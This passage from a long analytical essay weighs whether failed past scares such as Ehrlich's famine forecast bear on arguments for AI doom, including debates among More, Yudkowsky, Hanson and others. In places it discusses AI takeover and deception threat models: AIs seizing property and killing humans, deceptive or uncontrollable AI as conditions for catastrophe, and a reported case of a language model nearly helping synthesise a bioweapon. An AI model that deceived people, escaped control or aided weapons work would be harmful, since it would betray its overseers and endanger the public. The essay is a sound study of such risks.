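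Urgency is a poor sign of error, since someone warning of a real and imminent danger would sound urgent too. Neglecting adaptation is a much better sign, because it helps explain why the earlier forecasts failed. It is fair to ask whether Yudkowsky assumes that AI will grow more powerful quickly while methods of controlling it hardly improve. If he does, that would count against his argument even if the earlier forecasts had never been made. Those forecasts are useful mainly for suggesting where to look for a mistake.

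The argument also has a modest version and a strong one. The modest version, which Cannon attributes to More, is a call for better evidence. The strong version is that AI doom is one more false prophecy. Many people who worry about AI could accept the modest version and say that they have the evidence, and the discussion would then have to turn to AI itself.

Even the strong version doesn't establish the sixth step by itself. People insure their houses against fires they don't expect, because the insurance is cheap compared with the loss. To show that a pause or a ban would be a mistake, the veterans also need to show that it would have large downsides or do little good, and much of their other writing tries to do this.

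### Yudkowsky as the new Ehrlich

An ally published the strong version of the argument within days of Yudkowsky's article in *Time*. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) opens with "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come" and then reveals that Ehrlich said this, not Yudkowsky. The newsletter is not an Extropian publication, but it belongs to the same circles. The website Human Progress republished the essay, and More refers readers of his 2024 essay to the same site for data on the price of aluminium.

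According to Pessimists Archive, Ehrlich and Yudkowsky are both fatalists who think the disaster is already out of control, and both are too invested in their reputations to change their minds. Ehrlich wrote that the battle to feed humanity was over, and Yudkowsky said that children conceived in 2022 had only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. The essay attributes such fears to an evolved tendency to see impending doom where there is none.

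The kindergarten remark is the closest thing to a dated forecast that the essay finds from Yudkowsky. The children it refers to are due to start kindergarten in about 2028. If they all do, that will count only slightly against him, because he gave them a fair chance of living that long.

The comparison is more troubling when it turns to policy. Governments that feared overpopulation did terrible things. India sterilised people by force, and China limited most couples to one child. The essay likens these policies to Yudkowsky's willingness to destroy data centres from the air. It overstates Ehrlich's influence, since India had started a national family planning programme in 1952, sixteen years before his book. But it is right that sincere people who believe a catastrophe is coming may support coercion they would otherwise reject, which is a good reason to examine the proposed measures carefully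 whether or not the warning is true.

Pessimists Archive makes a technical argument as well as a historical one. Yudkowsky compares people fighting a superintelligence to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish, one of the best chess programs. Pessimists Archive responds that chess has fixed rules and that a program can practise it against itself millions of times, neither of which is true of the real world. A reader commented that this explains why chess programs came decades before general ones, but doesn't show that general ones are impossible. By then the exchange was about how machines learn, and no longer about Ehrlich.

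A second ally, the libertarian magazine Reason, drew up a longer list that June. Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* cites four warnings:

- In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at about three to one against humanity surviving the century, because of nuclear war.
- In 1968 Ehrlich forecast mass famine in the 1970s.
- Two years later S. Dillon Ripley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, forecast that 75 percent of living animal species would be extinct before 2000.
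- In 2002 the geologist Colin Campbell predicted that oil production would peak around 2022, possibly leading even to human extinction.

Reason draws only the modest conclusion that people should take fears about AI "with a grain of salt". Its objection to a pause depends on a further claim, that people learn a new technology's effects by trial and error and cannot foresee them. The open letter called for developers to be confident that a system was safe before they built it, which Reason argues would take almost perfect foresight. Yudkowsky could agree that people have poor foresight and draw the opposite conclusion, because he thinks humanity would not survive its first serious error with a superintelligence.

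### Why change might come slowly

In "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" (June 2025), More argues against the idea that machines will suddenly transform the world once they can think as well as people. Many Extropians once looked forward to this transformation, known as the Singularity. More instead expects a "surge", a period of fast progress limited by economic, organisational and psychological obstacles. He published a second part, "The Non-Singular Singularity", in August.

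More takes his examples from the history of business. Firms were slow to benefit from electricity and personal computers because they first had to change how they worked. Software that pools information about customers is useful only if salespeople enter their best leads, and they may not trust their colleagues enough to do so. Rules also differ between countries, and many people distrust new machines. He also doubts that a machine as intelligent as a person would quickly become a far more intelligent one. It could think faster, but he believes harder kinds of thinking would require new discoveries about intelligence.

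These examples are a kind of outside view based on past technologies instead of past warnings. They may well be a better guide to AI, because they concern how machines spread rather than how frightened people were. They are most useful for predicting how soon AI will change the economy. They are less useful for judging AI doom, because a laboratory that uses AI to design better AI doesn't need to wait for salespeople or foreign regulators. The need for chips, electricity and some way of acting in the physical world would still slow a hostile machine, but customers' reluctance to buy it would not.

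Hanson makes a similar argument in Quillette. He says most innovation has been gradual, even in fast periods such as the industrial revolution, and single inventions have rarely changed everything at once. He expects many organisations to supply competing AIs and to test them carefully, since they would be liable for any damage their AIs caused. He thinks the worst failures would resemble military coups or managers stealing from their firm's owners, which usually leave the rest of the world unharmed. Where a failure might hurt outsiders more than the firm responsible, he would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance.

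Hanson doesn't rule out extinction. He describes a revolution in which a coalition of AIs seizes everyone's property and most humans are killed or starve. He thinks such revolutions are rare among people mainly because the law punishes those who attempt them, and because anyone who starts one may become a victim of the next. He expects the same motives to restrain AIs, which requires someone strong enough to punish them. His argument is fairly convincing if there are many AIs of similar strength that need each other's cooperation, and much less so if one is far ahead or if they can all cooperate without us.

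According to Cannon, More also appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 computer chips or 100 loaves of bread, while a person can make one chip or ten loaves. If the person bakes ten loaves and sells them to the AI for five chips, she gets five times as many chips as she could have made herself. The AI also gains, because it could have made ten chips in the time it would need to bake ten loaves.

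In the example, the AI does better by trading with her than by ignoring her, but it would do better still by taking her bakery if it could bake 100 loaves an hour there. The comparative advantage argument applies only if both sides respect property, and More and Yudkowsky disagree partly about whether a superintelligence would. More seems to have anticipated this objection, because Cannon reports a second argument that doesn't depend on trade: many AIs with conflicting goals would compete, so no single one would be likely to take control.

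### The deaths caused by delay

More's main moral argument is the one he had used against Joy, that people die while a technology is delayed. Very roughly, 100,000 people die of age-related causes every day. If we assume, generously to More, that AI would end all of those deaths and that a six-month pause would delay the cure by six months, the pause would result in about 18 million more deaths.

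That is only about 0.2 percent of the people now alive. If we count only deaths among living people, the pause would be justified if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.2 percentage points. On the same assumptions, a twenty-year ban would lead to about 730 million deaths, so it would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about nine points. More's argument is therefore far stronger against the long ban that Yudkowsky wants than against the short pause in the open letter. Both thresholds would be lower if AI turned out to be worse at curing ageing than assumed, and much lower for anyone who also counts future generations.

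More called the six-month moratorium "a terrible idea". According to Cannon, More expected China and Russia to ignore it and perhaps catch up, and he also feared a "hardware overhang". Chips would keep improving during a pause, so a laboratory could train a much larger model as soon as it ended. People would then face one big jump instead of a series of small steps they could have learned from. This is a good objection to a pause that covers only training and is certain to end, though governments could reduce the problem by also limiting the number of chips.

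He still did not want AI companies to do as they liked. In Cannon's summary, he opposes connecting powerful AI to dangerous systems, prefers AI built for particular purposes to general AI, and asks for reasonable transparency. The exchange with Wood adds product recalls, contract law and insurance to these safeguards. These positions fit More's Proactionary Principle, which favours the freedom to innovate but allows precautions in proportion to the risk. He fears that a central agency would behave like the American nuclear regulator, and argues that such bodies respond to their own incentives and often end up serving the industries they oversee.

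Wood accepts that trial and error is a good way to learn when failures are local, but he distinguishes recoverable "harm" from irrecoverable "ruin". On this view, nuclear regulation might be far too strict for a power station and still be a reasonable model for regulating a machine that could kill everyone.

### Eight conditions for doom

In "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity" (2023), More quoted a list of conditions that would all have to hold for AI to cause a catastrophe. He took it from the writer Rohit Krishnan, whose essay, Strange Loop Canon's *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it*, calls the method the "Strange equation". Krishnan modelled it on the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying a series of factors. As Wood reproduces the list, the AI must:

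- have real intelligence
- be agentic, meaning that it pursues goals by its own actions
- be able to act in the world
- be uncontrollable
- be unique
- have an alien morality
- improve itself
- be deceptive

Suppose each condition has a 50 percent chance of holding, independently of the others. The chance that all eight hold is then

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5^8 ≈ 0.004

or about 0.4 percent. Someone who is quite unsure about every single condition can thus end up almost certain that there will be no catastrophe. This is a real insight, because a detailed story feels more convincing with each added detail while actually becoming less likely.

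But the result is very sensitive to the probability assigned to each condition. At 80 percent each, it is about 17 percent, and at 90 percent each, it is about 43 percent. The conditions are also unlikely to be independent. A machine that is truly intelligent and pursues its own goals is more likely to be able to deceive people, and one that deceives people is harder to control. If the first condition has a 50 percent chance and each of the others has a 90 percent chance once the earlier ones hold, the result is 0.5 × 0.9^7, or about 24 percent, which is 60 times the original estimate.

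Some of the conditions may not be necessary either. A hundred AIs that cared nothing for people could be as dangerous as one, so the AI doesn't have to be unique. An AI that is already too powerful to stop also doesn't have to deceive anyone.

Wood objected that More had described only one way for things to go wrong. An AI might have a design flaw, or someone might configure it badly or hack into it. It might face a situation its makers didn't foresee, or interact with other AIs in unexpected ways. The probabilities of these failures have to be added, not multiplied.

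Adding up the routes to disaster still gives a small total if each one is very unlikely. Four independent routes at 0.4 percent each give a total of about 1.6 percent. But if each route requires eight conditions, each 80 percent likely, the chance that at least one route leads to disaster is about 52 percent. The arithmetic can therefore support either More or Yudkowsky, depending on probabilities that nobody has measured.

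More replied three days later and took this objection more seriously than Wood's others. He admitted he had been "uneasy about the multiplicative approach". He said that after explaining it he had avoided using it, and had instead listed his own obstacles to disaster without multiplying anything. He still thought his approach was mostly right for AI doom.

The reply drops the tiny number but keeps the idea that a catastrophe would have to overcome several obstacles. It doesn't fully answer Wood, because extinction could come about in more than one way. The obstacles make extinction unlikely only if they stand in the way of every route that is at all likely.

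### The panel of January 2026

The January 2026 debate best shows which arguments the veterans choose when Yudkowsky is there to answer them. Stellar Moments reports that More found Yudkowsky's argument compelling as a story but not as a proof, and thought the scenarios in Yudkowsky's book had a preset conclusion. More asked why many AIs with different training and under different pressures should all turn against people, and why some wouldn't settle for a good enough result or make trade-offs. Yudkowsky answered that a machine with a thousand goals, none of them friendly to us, would look to us just like a machine with one.

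More also said that language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, were running short of good training data and had not done anything truly novel, so they might not lead to superintelligence. Progress since January has weakened this argument. His political objection doesn't depend on any particular technology. He argued that preventing AI everywhere would take a worldwide authoritarian regime, which would itself be an existential threat to human freedom.

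Anders Sandberg defended the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, in which every layer of protection has holes but a danger rarely gets through every layer. He conceded that it would fail eventually, and said the practical question was whether people could build enough layers. He also saw misuse as a greater danger than More did, and told the panel that he had nearly synthesised a bioweapon with the help of a language model.

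Natasha Vita-More argued for "bilateral alignment", in which people give some weight to the preferences of machines instead of only trying to control them. She also favoured merging with AI, as More had in his reply to Joy. Yudkowsky told the panel that he had "some hope" for a related idea, making humans more intelligent, because many people start out friendly and one can check whether they stay that way.

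Vita-More asked Yudkowsky what he would do about countries that broke an agreement not to build AI. He imagined North Korea doing so, and the United States and China bombing its data centres with conventional weapons. Sandberg thought treaties could have a lot of force, but he pointed out that AI is getting smaller and more efficient, so it would be harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, which need large enrichment plants.

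Neither Stellar Moments nor Mindplex reports that anyone on the panel brought up Ehrlich, Y2K or any other failed scare. Sandberg came closest to arguing from past cases, but he used dangers that had turned out to be real. He said that nuclear weapons needed top-down control, that antivirus companies and friendly hackers had kept computer viruses in check without it, and that AI might fall somewhere in between. Yudkowsky thought he and the others differed in their predictions, not their values. The predictions they argued about concerned how the machines would behave and what governments could do about them.

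## The case that past scares say little about AI

Yudkowsky grew up believing much of what More believes about past scares. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out*, in which the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle answered Ehrlich and the Club of Rome. His father used to say that present-day regulators would have outlawed the car to protect the saddle industry. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) explains how these lessons led him to overlook a real danger, although he still thought they were mostly right about the past.

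### A technophile's mistake

The young Yudkowsky divided history between the scientists and engineers who had raised living standards and the frightened or self-interested people who had opposed smallpox vaccination, anaesthetics in childbirth and the steam engine. When anyone said that technology has risks as well as benefits, he assumed they wanted either easy applause or an excuse to regulate it out of existence.

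In 2008, Yudkowsky still thought this suspicion had some basis. He cited an estimate that the American drug regulator's long approval process prevents 5,000 casualties a year by keeping out harmful drugs but causes between 20,000 and 120,000 by delaying useful ones. One reader objected that the estimate ignores the quack remedies that nobody tries to sell because they would never win approval. But even if the estimate is right, it doesn't support the conclusion Yudkowsky had drawn from such cases.

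He began to see this in 1997 or 1998, during an argument about nanotechnology. Some fellow technophiles claimed that defending against hostile nanomachines would be easy, and spoke of unassailable walls of diamond. He replied that diamond doesn't withstand a nuclear weapon, and that attackers had had the advantage since 1945. He then noticed for the first time that intelligent life might not survive. He had always known that new technology could kill people, but he had acted as if humanity could not die out.

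The drug estimate sensibly compares deaths from haste with deaths from delay, because most people survive either mistake and can change the rules afterwards. But the historical record can't include a mistake that killed everyone, so a long history of excessive caution about drugs and steam engines is a poor guide to a technology that might do so. Pournelle had given a similar warning about space travel, where a person who seals a pressure suit carelessly dies the first time. Yudkowsky had read the warning as describing something that happens to minor characters in novels.

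He had also assumed that he would be right if he did the opposite of the technophobes. But people who were wrong about vaccines can be right about something else, and their bad reasons for fearing one machine give us no reason to trust another.

### Choosing the comparison

The argument about reference classes started among the Extropians. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, an October 2005 post to their email list, Yudkowsky said there was no outside view of when AI would arrive. He thought people could take an outside view only if they could look up what happened the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing.

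Robin Hanson suggested a class anyway. He proposed counting how many events came true among those that someone had predicted while insisting that nothing like them had ever happened. Yudkowsky answered that anyone who invents a class after hearing the question already has some idea of the result. He asked why Hanson didn't use predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson (2005), in his reply under the same title, urged him not to reject an outside view for being imperfect, because the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view usually improves on it.

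Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2010 with *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, in which he examined the experiments that had given the outside view its good reputation. In one, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while those who simply named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average. In another, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days early but finished one day early, as they said they had with similar work in the past.

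Asking the students about last time works well because this year's essay is much like last year's. Yudkowsky compares it to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. He doubts that anyone has a similar set of past cases for AI, and he calls the dispute over which cases to use "reference class tennis". One commenter grouped the arrival of superintelligence with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had never come true. Hanson compared it to the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and growth became much faster after each. He projected that after the next such change, the economy would double every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose, he would pick the origin of life and the origin of human design, after which very little went on as before.

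Two people who compare AI to different things face the reference class problem. They can't establish beforehand whose comparison is right, although one of them will be able to claim afterwards that his was. Yudkowsky complains that people then say "outside view" as if the experiments on shopping had settled which comparison to use, and treat any further detail about AI as special pleading.

He makes the same complaint in *The Outside View's Domain*, a 2008 dialogue in which Plato argues that since people wake after sleeping, the dead must return to life. A sceptic named Phaecrinon points out that a candle doesn't relight itself. Plato can't show that death is more like sleep than a burnt-out candle, so he accuses Phaecrinon of making excuses for his own special case. Phaecrinon recommends arguing about internal causes, because people who disagree about those at least make different, testable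 predictions.

Yudkowsky has Plato reply that people who agree about internal causes may only be "coming to agreement on folly". The reply is good because two sides can find a dispute easy to conduct and still both reach the wrong answer.

Hanson replied in the comments on the 2010 essay that he had never tried to halt the conversation. He thought the real question was how well grounded each side's concepts were, and he suggested looking at how well other people had done when they reasoned from ideas such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". Yudkowsky allowed that Hanson usually didn't try to end arguments this way. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against someone who cites Ehrlich or Y2K and considers the matter closed. It is weaker against More, who used the past to ask for stronger evidence and then went on to discuss AI.

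### Several methods under one name

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, once recommended using the outside view far more often. By 2021 he thought the term did more harm than good, and in *Taboo “Outside View”* he asked people to stop using it. The term originally meant reference class forecasting, or going by a base rate. He had since heard people use it for at least seven other things, and he guessed that only about a fifth of uses still involved a reference class. His lists of things people call the outside view and things they call the inside view both include the same well-known model of when advanced AI would arrive.

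He was happy for people to go on using every method on the lists. He objected that methods with little evidence behind them were borrowing the good reputation of reference class forecasting. Several of them turn up in the argument from past scares:

| Method | How it appears in the argument about AI |
|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | Counting how many predicted disasters happened, true warnings included |
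| Analogy | Pessimists Archive comparing Yudkowsky with Ehrlich |
| Trend extrapolation | Hanson expecting gradual change because most past innovation was gradual |
| Bias correction | More discounting predictions of doom because people enjoy imagining the apocalypse |
| Anti-weirdness heuristic | Human Progress dismissing Yudkowsky as a "doomsday cultist" |

Kokotajlo describes analogy as a reference class with lower standards, because it can rest on a few cases and looser similarities. By that definition, most of what the veterans and their allies have offered is analogy. Analogy can still be useful, but the experiments with students and shoppers aren't evidence for it.

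A reviewer of Kokotajlo's post found the old distinction helpful in his own life and thought a permanent ban went too far. Another reader kept both terms because one refers to looking for patterns and the other to looking for causes. They have a point, and the veterans' argument is easier to follow with both terms. But it is worth asking every time, as Kokotajlo does, which method the speaker is using.

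### Alexander and the coffee argument

Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, tried harder than most of Yudkowsky's sympathisers to find a good version of the argument. He had read a thread about rulers who feared that coffee would cause trouble, whose moral was that fears about AI would prove just as silly. In *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), he asks how one mistaken fear could show anything about another. He says that somebody once wrongly believed halibut weren't fish, but it doesn't follow that AI is a fish.

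The speaker may mean that most technologies turn out well, but the same people also cite overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. Or they may mean that prophecies of doom have a terrible record because the world has never ended. Neither reading explains the coffee example. The second also doesn't fit overpopulation and global cooling, which were supposed to kill many people, not everyone, and Alexander points out that mass deaths do happen, as in the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS.

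The example might instead be an existence proof that people can be sure of a danger and be wrong. That refutes only people who are 100 percent certain of AI doom, and there are hardly any. Alexander notes that you can't persuade someone he'll win the lottery by telling him about a person who won.

Alexander next considers whether the coffee example is meant to remind people of many other panics, such as those about marijuana and violent video games. If so, the sceptic also has to consider neglected dangers such as tobacco, lead in petrol and the painkiller OxyContin, which too few people worried about until each had done great harm. For the reminder to support the sceptic's case, someone would have to show that needless panics are more common than neglected dangers. Alexander thinks nobody has done this and that it may be impossible, though he admits that demanding such proof everywhere would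 rule out more than 90 percent of discussion. He gives the same answer to the claim that people are biased towards worry, since they may be equally biased towards ignoring unpleasant things.

Finally, the coffee scare might be one small piece of evidence among many. Alexander compares this to arguing that Russia will win its war with Ukraine because it has good tanks. If the speaker went looking for facts that favour Russia, the tanks are almost no evidence, because every large army is good at something. The same is true of a list of failed scares compiled to show that scares fail. Even if ninety out of a hundred serious warnings had come true, a sceptic could still list the ten that had not.

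Alexander admits that his own side argues this way too. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one. Alexander had found this a useful warning against calling superintelligence impossible, but now sees that it has the same form as the coffee argument.

Alexander's readers suggested better versions of the argument. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one proposed that most threats fail to materialise when the people announcing them benefit from being believed. Another described an acquaintance who distrusts only experts' long-range predictions, and who would answer Alexander's list of mass deaths by saying that nobody had predicted them far enough ahead. Sensible people use both heuristics. The first is hard to apply to AI, because the companies building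 it benefit from confidence in it as well as from talk of its power.

Even the fear of coffee had some basis. Kings worried that coffee houses would lead to revolution, and Alexander notes that people did use them to organise revolutions. In *the doomers were right*, the blogger algon33 argues that other popular examples also had some basis, since machines did put textile workers out of work and writing did weaken the habit of memorising long poems. He thinks the benefits outweighed the losses and that the alarmists expected far more ruin than came. Sceptics can therefore still use these examples to show that people exaggerate, but not that there was nothing to fear.

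Alexander defeats the claim that an old mistake shows AI to be safe, but More's modest call for strong evidence survives.

### Judging a danger by its mechanism

If past warnings can't settle the question, Yudkowsky thinks people should ask how the disaster would happen and whether each step is likely. A tenant whose smoke alarm has gone off nineteen times because of burnt toast will reasonably suspect toast the twentieth time. But if she walks into the kitchen and sees the curtains on fire, the earlier alarms no longer matter.

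In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training an AI resembles evolution, which selects for results without determining what the resulting creature will want. Peacocks have enormous tails because early peahens came to prefer them. If evolution ran again in very similar circumstances, they think, it would produce something wildly different. Training could likewise give an AI aims that nobody chose, even if it usually behaves helpfully. Once it was more intelligent than people, it could invent its own factories and use the Earth's resources for those aims. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that people would then tend to die "as a side effect". *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the book's website, compares the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. Yudkowsky and Soares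 mean that death is very probable, but they don't claim it is certain.

One can examine this account without mentioning Ehrlich. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* finds a tension between two of its claims: that some systems are too complex for anyone to predict in detail, however clever, and that a superintelligence would master biology and quickly design new forms of life. Defenders of the account could reply that an AI would run experiments, as human engineers do, but experiments take time and might give people a chance to notice. This is the kind of disagreement Yudkowsky asked for, because it concerns something that could turn out either way.

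### Earlier scares had mechanisms too

The veterans' best answer is that people who believed in earlier disasters also thought they knew how those disasters would happen. Ehrlich could explain why population would outrun food. The Club of Rome had a computer model. Drexler's arithmetic for self-copying machines was correct. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists several ways nuclear war was predicted to end civilisation, including the explosions themselves, radiation and nuclear winter, and puts AI at the end of a long series of such predictions. If intelligent people found each mechanism convincing at the time, finding the AI mechanism convincing is weak evidence that it is right.

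Hanson's 2005 remark about the inside view leads to the same conclusion, although he and Yudkowsky were discussing when AI would arrive, not whether it would kill anyone. Most of Alexander's objections don't apply to this version of the argument. It concerns the reliability of a particular way of thinking, so it doesn't matter that famine and nanotechnology have little in common.

Yudkowsky's own history strengthens the answer. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that he has made dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions at every stage of his career. His 2008 essay contains a more damaging example. He was already planning to build AI when he accepted that nanotechnology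 could end humanity, and he concluded that he should build AI at full speed so that it would arrive first. He found the mechanism for a nanotechnology disaster compelling, and it gave him a new reason to rush towards what he now considers the greater danger.

Shariatmadari adds that a person can be overconfident, inconsistent and a serial prophet of doom "and still be right". That is true, and it is a reason to check Yudkowsky's argument independently, but not to trust his judgment about which steps are likely.

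The rejoinder is limited because true warnings also come with mechanisms. Yudkowsky and Soares cite leaded petrol and the Chornobyl reactor, where people minimised a risk that others could explain. A convincing mechanism therefore doesn't distinguish true warnings from false ones, and it is more useful to ask what happened when someone tested it. Physicists measured the neutrons released by splitting uranium years before anyone built a bomb. The Sussex team, by contrast, discredited the Club of Rome's models by running them on the 19th century, and didn't need to count how often earlier warnings had been wrong.

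If detailed reasoning about new technology is unreliable, the veterans' reassuring arguments are unreliable too. The technophiles of the 1990s had a reassuring story about diamond walls, and the veterans now have theirs about competing AIs and slow adoption. Someone who distrusted all such reasoning equally would be quite unsure about AI. Yudkowsky would have to give up much of his confidence to accept that position, but it wouldn't give the veterans much comfort either.

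### What each side would have to show

Lawfare's review of the book identifies three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard it is to give an AI the right aims, whether an AI with the wrong ones would defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The third may matter most to the veterans, who expect people to learn from the failures of weaker machines. Yudkowsky therefore has to show that those failures won't come in time or that people won't learn enough from them.

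Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book doesn't supply the evidence that its title leads readers to expect. They write for an AI company, Mechanize, and have a stake in the answer, but the complaint is reasonable. An analogy with peacocks makes the mechanism easier to understand but doesn't test it. Yudkowsky would do better to predict how weaker AIs will behave if he is right and how they will behave if he is wrong. A veteran of past scares who saw several such predictions succeed would have a record of success to go on, which Ehrlich's readers never had.

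The veterans would have to choose their cases by a rule that someone could apply without knowing how each case ended, and include the warnings that came true. They would also have to show that the argument about AI shares a particular mistake with the failed forecasts. The obvious candidate is neglect of adaptation. It would help if they explained which adaptation Yudkowsky has missed, as More explained which one the aluminium forecast had missed.

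The veterans don't have to prove that AI is safe to change Yudkowsky's conclusion. In the 2008 dialogue, Phaecrinon says reasoning about the internals of something new is so uncertain that even a tentative conclusion needs support that is "extremely lopsided". If the veterans could show that one necessary step in his argument is about as likely to fail as to hold, Yudkowsky's near-certainty would not meet the standard he had Phaecrinon state.

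## Population forecasts and Y2K: what was predicted and what happened

The grey goo warning is untested because nobody has built the machine it describes. Paul Ehrlich and the people who warned about Y2K gave dates that have now passed, so their forecasts are a better test of the veterans' premise that past scares failed. Ehrlich was plainly wrong about famine. Y2K was a real fault, repaired at enormous expense, and people still disagree about how much of the work was necessary.

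### Ehrlich's forecast

In the revised 1971 edition of *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich wrote that "hundreds of millions of people will starve to death" in the 1970s and 1980s. The first edition (Ehrlich, 1968) mentioned only the 1970s. He expected at least ten million people, most of them children, to starve each year in the 1970s, and far more before the end of the century.

Ehrlich reasoned from doubling times. A population that grows by 2 percent a year doubles in about 35 years, not 50, because the people it gains have children too. Some poor countries were growing much faster, with Kenya's population doubling every 23 years and El Salvador's every 21. Such a country has to double its food, roads, doctors and teachers in that time just to maintain its standard of living. He thought food production in poor countries was already falling a little further behind population growth each year.

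He also wrote that the deaths would come despite any crash programmes, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. He thought more food could save many lives, but only for a while unless governments also controlled population. Someone who predicts a disaster whatever people do can't claim afterwards to have averted it.

### Why the famines didn't come

The world death rate fell from 13 per thousand people in 1965–74 to 10 per thousand in 1985–90, according to an encyclopedia article on *The Population Bomb*. Terrible famines did occur, including those in Bangladesh in 1974, Cambodia in the late 1970s and Ethiopia in the mid-1980s. But the usual estimates of deaths from all famines in the 1970s and 1980s add up to millions, not hundreds of millions, and war or government policy made several of the worst famines much deadlier.

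Counting only famines is a little unfair to Ehrlich, because chronic hunger also kills people by leaving them too weak to survive ordinary diseases. The same article reports that in 2009 he put deaths from hunger since 1968 at 200 to 300 million. Even if he was right, that averages about five to seven million a year, which is below the minimum he forecast for the 1970s.

He was nearly right about the number of people, however. There were about 3.5 billion in 1968. If that number had kept doubling every 35 years, then by 1990 it would have reached

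3.5 billion × 2^(22/35) ≈ 5.4 billion

and the actual figure was about 5.3 billion. Falling birth rates therefore explain very little of his error about the 1970s and 1980s. The extra people arrived almost on schedule, and farmers fed them.

Farmers managed this largely through the Green Revolution, the spread of new varieties of wheat and rice to poor countries from the 1960s. Traditional wheat grows tall and top-heavy when heavily fertilised, then falls over. The American plant breeder Norman Borlaug, working in Mexico, bred short wheat with stalks strong enough to carry the heavier grain. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. The world's population has more than doubled since Ehrlich wrote, and the average person has about 24 percent more calories to eat, according to the encyclopedia article.

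The economists Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin estimated in 2003 that without the new varieties, people in developing countries would have had about 13 or 14 percent fewer calories by 2000. That would have meant much more hunger, especially among children. But the estimate also suggests that the new varieties were only part of the reason Ehrlich was wrong, since without them farmers would have ploughed more land and poor countries would have imported more food.

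Birth rates matter much more to what has happened since 1990. At the old rate of doubling, there would now be almost 11 billion people, but there are 8.2 billion. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), an essay by a historian, forecasts a peak of around 10.5 billion later this century. The average woman had about five children in the late 1960s and has between two and three now. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Birth dearth' worries pale in comparison to overpopulation* reported a fall from six births per mother in 1972 to about 2.9 in 2008, figures that fit developing countries better than the whole world.

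Demographers call this change the demographic transition. Death rates fall first, so the population grows quickly for some decades, and then parents choose to have fewer children. Ehrlich knew about the transition in rich countries but wrote that there was "no sign" of one in poor countries. He also thought that populations would still double about every 70 years after the transition. He gave Japan a doubling time of 63 years, but its population is now shrinking. ACOUP argues that alarm about overpopulation lasted as long as it did because people assumed that only white populations would go through the transition. The transition has often gone faster in countries that became rich later.

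### Whether the warnings helped

Indian farmers were already planting the new wheat when Ehrlich's book appeared, so the book doesn't deserve credit for the Green Revolution. But fear of famine long predated the book and was one reason American foundations paid for the research. Borlaug shared that fear. When he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, he said the new crops had given humanity a breathing space of perhaps thirty years, and that population growth still had to slow.

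Some of the people who were alarmed therefore helped to prevent what they feared. Ehrlich's forecast was still wrong, since he had said it was too late for prevention, but their work is a reason to doubt that the world would have fed itself as well if nobody had worried.

Worry about population also led to funding for family planning programmes, and at least some of them worked. In the Matlab area of Bangladesh, health workers began in 1977 to visit women at home in about half the villages and offer them contraceptives. Women in those villages later had roughly 15 percent fewer children than women in the others, where births were also falling. When Ehrlich explained the worldwide fall in birth rates to The Christian Science Monitor, he listed contraception, women's education, new jobs for women and the rising cost of a large family, none of which requires force.

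### The bet over five metals

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would always overcome scarcity, offered to bet that raw materials would become cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues accepted. They chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and worked out how much of each metal $200 would buy that September. If those amounts together cost more than $1,000 ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's group would pay him.

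The world gained more than 800 million people over the decade, and all five metals became cheaper. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07, which meant the metals had lost more than half their value.

Simon was right about the decade, but he was also lucky. Metal prices were high in 1980 after the booms of the 1970s, and the price of tin collapsed in 1985 when an international body that had been supporting it ran out of money. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later recalculated the bet for ten-year periods from 1900 onwards and found that Ehrlich would have won about six in ten of them. The periods overlap, so the results are far from independent, but they are still a better guide than one decade.

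Those hypothetical wins don't show that the world was running out of metal, because wars and economic booms also raise prices. The bet also didn't test Ehrlich's main forecast, which was about food. Simon's win fits Max More's account of how people respond to scarcity, but that account could easily have been true in a decade when Simon would have lost. The famine forecast failed much more clearly than the metals forecast, so it is better evidence for the veterans.

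### What alarm about population cost

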